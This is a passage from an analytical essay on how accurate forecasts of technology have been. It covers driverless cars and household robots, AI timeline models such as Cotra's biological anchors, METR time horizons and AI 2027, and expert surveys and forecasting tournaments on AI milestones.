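Passengers don't see the cost of the people who help driverless cars. Besides the remote staff, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks like closing a door that a customer left open. Brooks argues that the number of human interventions will decide whether the business makes a profit.

Regulators and the public also affect how quickly driverless cars spread. General Motors' taxi company, Cruise, ran a regular service in central San Francisco before Waymo did. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, California suspended its licence, and General Motors closed the business the following year. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars caused traffic jams lasting hours as crowds gathered for fireworks. Someone picturing a car that drives well would not have thought of these problems,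 and RAND's arithmetic doesn't include them either. A written model helps with such problems only if its maker thinks to include them.

### Robots in the home

Forecasts for household robots now resemble those made in 2016 for driverless cars. Brooks cites a chief executive who says that humanoid robots will be in 10% of American homes by 2030. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than most, but it is much harder for a robot to work in a home than in a factory.

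By August 2026 Brooks had seen no lab demonstration of a robot that could cope with the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of an ordinary home. He says the "homes" in promotional videos are film sets with wide clear floors, and the dances and somersaults are routines practised for one particular surface. In January he had said that the robots shown to visitors in person always had a remote human operator, couldn't get up after falling, and had batteries that lasted minutes. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company filmed a humanoid delivering a package from a van, and he thinks robots are not much closer to doing this for real.

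Brooks has a stake in this, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he decides what counts as a demonstration. But some people who sell humanoids agree with him. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which several startup founders tried to lower expectations. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

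Brooks objects that no technology has ever spread as fast as the 10% forecast requires, and a short calculation supports him. Ten per cent of American homes is about 13 million. Even on the generous assumption that 10,000 homes had a humanoid robot at the start of 2026, the number would have to grow 1,300-fold by the end of 2030, more than quadrupling every year for five years.

The growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is a more realistic guide. Total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year. Brooks calls that rate very high for any complex technology and admits he did not foresee it. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become 13 million after about 22 years, around 2048. Starting with 100,000 would bring the date forward by only seven years.

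## How accurate have explicit models of AI timelines been?

The milestones in the best-known AI timeline models have not happened yet, so nobody can score the predicted dates. But people can now check some of the models' assumptions, such as how fast companies would add computing power, and some modellers' predictions of what would happen along the way.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when companies could train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with biology to guess how much computation training would take, then worked out when a company could afford it.

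Cotra chose several biological comparisons, or anchors, for how many arithmetic operations a transformative system would take to train, and weighted them by plausibility. Some start from the computing power of the human brain and depend on whether the AI must learn from tasks that last seconds, weeks or years. Another adds up the computation in the brains of all animals over all of evolution. The resulting estimate was very roughly a trillion times the number of operations used to train GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, which took about 10²³.

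The other inputs are the price of computation, the amount companies will spend on it and the efficiency of the algorithms. If G is the factor by which these three together raise the effective computation each year, then

years to go = log(required computation ÷ present computation) ÷ log(G)

This is the simplest timeline model, but with a yearly growth factor instead of a doubling time. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and she gave it about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036.

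Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's inputs in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison with data from the research group Epoch AI. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped write AI 2027, a scenario with much earlier dates. He found that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, left out the length of training runs, which also grew, and made her biggest mistake on algorithms.

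| Yearly growth in | Cotra's assumption | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per training run | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Both together | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 is Cotra's total divided by her figure for algorithms. Over five years, an efficiency gain of 30% a year compounds to about 4-fold, and a gain of 200% a year compounds to about 240-fold. With the growth in computation included, the five-year increase is 600-fold under Cotra's assumptions and 140,000-fold under Epoch's estimates.

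The formula shows how much each mistake matters. The next table uses a gap of a trillion and a start in mid-2020.

| Version of the model | Yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Correcting only the computation | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Correcting only the algorithms | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Correcting both | 10.7× | 2032 |

Cotra's full model gave a later date than this short version, partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast. But correcting the assumption about algorithms alone accounts for nine of the ten years between the dates in the first and last rows.

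The anchors attracted most of the criticism but mattered much less. If the compute requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves by 1.8 years under Cotra's growth rate and by one year under Epoch's. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

### How one input went wrong

Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation programmers needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means the computation needed halved about every 16 months and efficiency improved by 68% a year.

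Cotra thought the measured rate of 68% a year was probably too fast for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like AlexNet's but not at a system nobody had built. She lowered it to about 30%. With 68%, the short version of the model would have given 2038 instead of 2042. The rest of the error was in the data. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains.

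She had warned in her report that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things, since a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, objected that she had entered algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed rate instead of a range. A range that included much faster progress would have made early dates more likely. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as 2030, where many forecasts now centre.

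Tom Davidson's later version of the model accounted for AI's help with AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox's correction of that version gives 2030. AGI has not arrived, so the corrected date is supported only by its agreement with other current forecasts, many of which use the same data on computing power. The scores for the inputs are much more reliable, because Epoch measured them.

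### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He didn't think the amount of computation in a brain was much evidence of how much a very different machine would need. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that no estimate of "algorithmic progress" would cover, and to find them sooner if the existing approach would take until the 2050s. He therefore expected AGI much earlier than Cotra did.

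According to Alexander, no such shift in approach had happened by early 2026, and more computation had kept producing better AI, much as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of her error but wrong about the reason. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, two years after the report.

The two sides still disagree about whether intuition would have done better. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argues that Open Philanthropy's 30-year median was badly wrong and shaped which research it funded. One commenter, who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy, considered models based on computing power flawed but better than every alternative, including asking oneself how close AGI is and how fast the field is moving.

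His defence has some force, because he recalls that most people in 2020 thought AGI was a long way off. Cotra's forecast was earlier than theirs but later than Yudkowsky's. One forecaster's hunch looking good afterwards is weak evidence for hunches, since somebody's usually will. Nobody in 2020 collected a sample of direct guesses that used Cotra's definition.

### The time horizon since 2025

Forecasters have since shifted their focus from computation to what AI systems can do. The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. The table shows how the record time horizon has grown.

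| AI system | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Over 16 hours |
| Best models | November 2026 | About a working week |

An increase from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours in 15 and a half months is 4.1 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. That fits the doubling time of about 3.6 months reported with the November results.

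METR's 2025 paper extended the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months, and forecast a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) in 2030. In January 2026 one of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), thought that forecast had held up well. But a horizon of 40 hours is only 2.1 doublings short of a month of work, and at the present pace AI would get there in mid-2027, about three years ahead of the forecast. Like Cotra's model, the simple trend has been too slow so far because its growth rate came from a period of slower progress.

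METR's recent measurements are rough. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks METR was using in May took people 16 hours or longer. Cotra reported that the estimate for Opus 4.6 relied heavily on 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, of which the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. METR also ignores failed attempts when it times its human experts. ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which is at most about half a doubling, or two months of progress.

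A more serious problem is that the horizon leaves out differences between tasks. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. If that horizon grows equally fast, AI is 19 to 24 months further behind on such work. Even on software, a 50% horizon is an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

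The November update also added more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer than debugging to choosing what to research next.

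For the best systems, Naam found an even wider gap between benchmarks and real work inside the companies. At 80% success, he puts the benchmark horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, and the horizon on real work at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. The OpenAI gap is about seven doublings, or just over two years of progress at the present pace.

### AI 2027 and its curve

In April 2025 a group now called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI learns to do all of a leading company's programming in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The group also forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In one of the forecast's two models, the group started from the time horizon, guessed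 the horizon such a coder would need, and calculated how long the remaining doublings would take.

The AI 2027 story was faster than the team writing it expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Scott Alexander suggested reading it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

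The forecast allowed for the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the one before, which makes the trend superexponential. Let d be the time the next doubling takes, let g be the factor by which each later doubling is longer or shorter, and let N be the number of doublings needed. Then

time to go = d × (1 − gᴺ) ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose the first doubling takes four months (d = 4), 12 doublings are needed (N = 12), and each takes 10% less time than the last (g = 0.9). The 12 doublings then take 29 months, compared with 48 if the doubling time stays constant. As N grows, gᴺ shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds 40 months. The curve reaches an infinite horizon at 40 months, whatever the starting level.

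The pseudonymous critic titotal objected to this feature in June 2025. If today's horizon were 64 times shorter, a trend with a constant doubling time would need six more doublings, which would take 24 more months, but a trend with a shrinking doubling time would need only five more months. A forecast that uses the shrinking doubling time therefore depends very little on how good AI is today and very much on the assumed shrinkage, for which there was hardly any evidence. METR had fitted both kinds of curve to models released from 2019 to early 2025, and the curve with a constant doubling time fitted much better than the one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

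The curve was based on the argument that an AI able to do anything a person can should have no upper limit on its horizon, so at some point the horizon has to grow faster than any steady trend. The forecast depended on when that speed-up starts, which the argument doesn't establish.

By August 2025, the critics seemed to be right. AI 2027's accelerating line projected an 80% time horizon of about four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), where one reader could not see how anyone would close an eightfold gap in the remaining months. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the best system METR had measured by December, had only just passed four hours at the easier standard of 50% success.

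But the doubling time has since fallen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. A steadily shrinking doubling time could produce this series, but so could a single change of pace around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Alexander favors the second explanation. The two explanations give similar horizons today but very different ones for 2028.

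### The authors grade themselves

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each prediction a pace, which is 100% if reality kept up with the scenario and 50% if it moved half as fast, and estimated an overall pace of about 65%. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

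In the story, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 0.65 times that pace, it would start about 32 months after publication, in late 2027, and end after about 49 months, in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

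The 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published every prediction and their reasons for averaging this way, which is more than most forecasters do. Still, they were grading their own predictions, and it is hard for others to check their verdict that most of the story's qualitative predictions were on pace.

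In August they said their biggest error was on public attention to AI, since the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress. The amount by which AI sped up the companies' own research, which mattered more to the story, was also far behind their forecast, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. The story's revenue forecast was more accurate.

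### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025 the group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how computing power, researchers and AI labour improve AI, and how the improved AI then speeds up the research. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. In the first version, this milestone came about three years later than in the old model, mostly because the group expected less speed-up from AI before full automation.

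METR points out that this model, too, is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Changing the input for how much harder or easier each doubling becomes, like g above, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Small changes in g have a large effect in the formula. If 12 doublings remain and the next takes four months, the wait is 2.4 years if g is 0.9, four years if it is 1 and 7.1 years if it is 1.1.

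The next table shows how two of the authors' medians moved. The milestones differ, so only the middle rows are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
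| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved to later dates during 2025, which he attributed to better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original forecast, had given the most cautious date of the contributors, 2032, and the others moved towards that date during the year.

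In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the main reasons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Suppose the best AI had an 80% time horizon of an hour and a half. Reaching three years of work would then take 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. So roughly three-quarters of the reduction came from the shorter doubling time and one-quarter from the lower requirement, which was based on an impression of a new product.

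Even the doubling time had changed partly because METR changed its tasks. For models since 2023, METR measured a doubling time of 165 days (5.4 months) with the old tasks and 131 days (4.3 months) with the new ones, close to Kokotajlo's two figures.

### Anchoring on speed-up and revenue

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some faith in the time horizon because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they added two other ways to estimate how far away an Automated Coder is.

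The one they like best uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

months to go = log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)) × doubling time in months

Kokotajlo guessed a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These guesses imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028. The present uplift is very uncertain, so the next table varies it and keeps his other two numbers fixed.

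| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks biased downward | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

The doubling time is no more certain. The productivity multiplier in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. This was corrected to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had raised the last figure. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because colleagues he respects thought progress felt slower. The formula is simple and easy to inspect, but two of its three inputs come from people's impressions of their own productivity.

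The other new anchor is revenue. The model uses a fitted curve to link the leading company's yearly revenue to a general index of AI capability. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The model then relies on a guess about how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

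Each author gives the three methods weights that add up to 1, and the model combines the results:

P(arrival by year t) = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + w₃ × P₃

For instance, if the methods gave 60%, 40% and 50% for the end of 2028, and the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined forecast would be 52%. When the methods disagree, the combined forecast usually covers a wider range of dates than any single forecast, which guards against relying entirely on one method.

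Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave basically the same answer, and he became a little more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and all three feed into the same simulation of computing power and research. A mistake there would shift every answer the same way.

### The November surprise

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, after getting unusually close access to the company. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

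Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the set. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in AI 2027, although in August they had judged this measure to be far behind that scenario.

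All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors reached similar dates using several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
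| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date needs the most caution. It comes from running the model many times with different inputs, discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate, and reading the date off the rest. With Kokotajlo's inputs, more than 96% of the runs are discarded. The surviving runs combine unusual input values and still assume that the model's structure is right. When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the forecaster should also raise the probability that the model is wrong. A search for faults in this model had not led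 to strong conclusions by the time of publication. The dates moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The 1.7 is itself an estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If progress at Anthropic is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI cannot have sped it up by more than a factor of 1.3, and the model's prediction may not have been far off.

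Readers disagree about the implications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Naam thinks that real-work data from OpenAI and Google point to much slower progress, and he criticises Anthropic for withholding figures that could settle the matter. Because the forecasts are for 2027, it will soon be clear who is closer.

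### Did the models lead the forecasters or follow them?

Sometimes the models changed the authors' forecasts. Their dates moved later in 2025 partly because they built a better model, and most of the change in April 2026 came from new measurements of the doubling time, which changed the date their formula gave. Without the formula, it would have been hard to tell how far a doubling time of four months instead of 5.5 should move a forecast.

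At other times the judgement came first. Kokotajlo lowered a requirement in the model after a product impressed him. When a reader asked why his dates were so much earlier than Lifland's, AI Futures Project replied that the biggest difference outside the model's inputs was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading. FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2031 mainly because the news had begun to resemble the story, not because of a new calculation. In November everyone changed their minds because of a report, and the authors selected the model's runs to fit it.

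To reduce this risk, the authors tried in August to choose their inputs without looking at the resulting dates. That was the right safeguard, but they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs for it.

Modellers also adjust a model's output afterwards, which allows a rough test of whether judgement improves it. When the AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, Lifland said 2030, to allow for mistakes he could not foresee. In August 2026 he thought his later date looked better than the model's. By November he was forecasting a more advanced milestone for 2027. If that forecast is right, the model's date was too late and his own was even further off.

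Brendan Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he cut this to 60% because the model seemed overconfident. Cotra made a similar adjustment in 2020, lowering the measured rate of algorithmic progress from 68% to 30%, which made her forecast less accurate. In January 2026 she raised her time horizon forecast from just under 20 hours to 24, which brought it closer to the horizon METR later measured.

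In three of these four cases, the forecaster adjusted a calculated figure towards slower progress. Cotra's adjustment in 2020 was a mistake, and if the November forecasts are roughly right, Lifland's and Halstead's were mistakes too. If progress stalls at the kinds of judgement that METR's newest tasks measure, Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments will look wise. The forecasters treated predicting slower progress as the safer way to correct a model, but the two errors measurable so far, in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress and METR's 2030 extrapolation, were both too slow even before any adjustment.

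## How accurate have surveys and panels been about AI?

Since 2016, survey teams have asked thousands of people when AI will reach particular milestones. They ask for a date or a probability but rarely for a calculation, so most answers are holistic judgements, though some respondents extend a trend in their heads first.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The group repeated the survey in 2022 and in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those who received the invitation.

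### Two wordings, 70 years apart

In each round, the team asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The table shows the year by which each event had a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
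|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, not decades later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. They told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but respondents would have to expect a very long disruption for that to add 69 years. The people answering about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. Picturing the hardest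 case may have pushed their dates back.

The wording of the question also affects the forecast. The team asked half the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a 50% chance, and the other half for its chance of happening within 10, 20 or 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. In the simplest timeline model, moving a date that far would require doubling the doubling time. Levermore (2023) gives an example from the 2016 survey. Researchers thought AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years, but when asked directly for the chance within ten years, they said 27.5%.

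The respondents were experts answering about their own field, and neither seniority nor number of citations made a significant difference to the dates they gave. A forecast that changes by decades when the question is reworded can't contain much information about the decade. Most respondents had probably never worked out a date before taking the survey, which took about 15 minutes.

The combined date for when AI could do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019, gave 2060 for a similar milestone. The date moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Oddly, the dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

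### Which milestones came early?

Levermore scored the 2016 survey's narrower tasks in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32, and the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score to 0.27 or 0.29. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks were easier.

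Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reached a similar verdict on the 2016 survey. He counted six predicted dates that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and by his reckoning it did so that year. They also expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and fold laundry by about 2022, but it had done neither when he wrote in 2023.

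The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander found nine milestones that arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none that arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. His tables may understate the problem, because he marks two more milestones as reached in his first table but unreached in his second.

Some of the nine milestones had already been reached when the researchers were surveyed. An AI called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but in 2022 the researchers expected that level of play in 2027. These milestones don't account for all of the error, because ChatGPT met five others about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. They also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order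 they expected and the order in which AI did them.

Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten for something of medium difficulty, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's date moved three years later, compared with no change if the researchers had been forecasting a fixed date and six years if they had only been repeating the same number of years. This habit caused little error in 2016, when many medium-sounding tasks really were five to ten years away, but by 2022 those tasks were months away.

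### Mathematics

The largest errors so far concern mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, by 2050. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2027. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and were proving open conjectures by October 2026, so Putnam-level performance was feasible by 2026 at the latest. The 2016 date was therefore at least 24 years too late, while the 2022 date was close.

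Grace and her colleagues also asked when AI could solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. In 2023 the researchers' combined answer was 27 years, or 2050. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). It was one of hundreds of results from a model that worked mostly from a single prompt per problem, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, although a mathematician at Anthropic guided the early part of that work. The forecast was 24 years too late.

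A related milestone, AI routinely proving theorems worthy of the top journals, is harder to score. The definition also requires the AI to think of the theorems itself, whereas people chose the problems OpenAI's AI worked on. In 2023, researchers expected AI to reach this milestone by 2045. That forecast had hardly changed since 2022, though many of the others had.

### The 2022 tournament

Machine learning researchers may know their field without knowing how to forecast. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI and other threats to humanity. Over four months, they gave probabilities, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

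Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Four of the AI questions were about how well systems would do on tests. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY a test of understanding long texts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

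| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, so the specialists were only slightly less wrong. The four surprises are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same improvement in language models lies behind them all. But forecasters had made the same mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The true scores fell in the far right tail of their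 predicted distributions.

In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so superforecasters, who did worse than specialists on AI, presumably did better on other questions.

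*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the tournament's longer-range forecasts. Superforecasters expected a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, along with tests of knowledge, programming and a video game, in 2060. AI specialists expected it in 2046, but there were only nine of them. Some of the answers contradict each other. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, even though the later deadline includes all the earlier years.

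Hadshar also reports that when the institute replaced some of Cotra's inputs to her biological anchors model with the superforecasters' estimates, the median date for transformative AI became roughly 2080. Cotra's own updated forecast was 2040. The model's arithmetic was the same in both cases, so the 40-year difference came from the judgements used as inputs.

### A standing panel

In June 2025 the institute started a panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists, superforecasters and members of the public, and it plans to survey them for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, about three times as long as researchers spent on the AI Impacts survey.

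Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

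Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent in both groups thought 80% likely. Someone who held the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts' date is surprisingly late compared with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave 2047 for machines that do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. It is later even though the panel was asked about an easier target after three more years of fast progress. The respondents were different people, though, and the wording effects described above are large enough to account for the difference.

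Strictly, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is a question about the panel's own future opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* and the report behind it after titotal, the critic of AI 2027, found an error involving a question of this type.

### Forecasting one year ahead

People forecast much more accurately over shorter periods when they had recent numbers to work from. At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI results for 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

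| Measure | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
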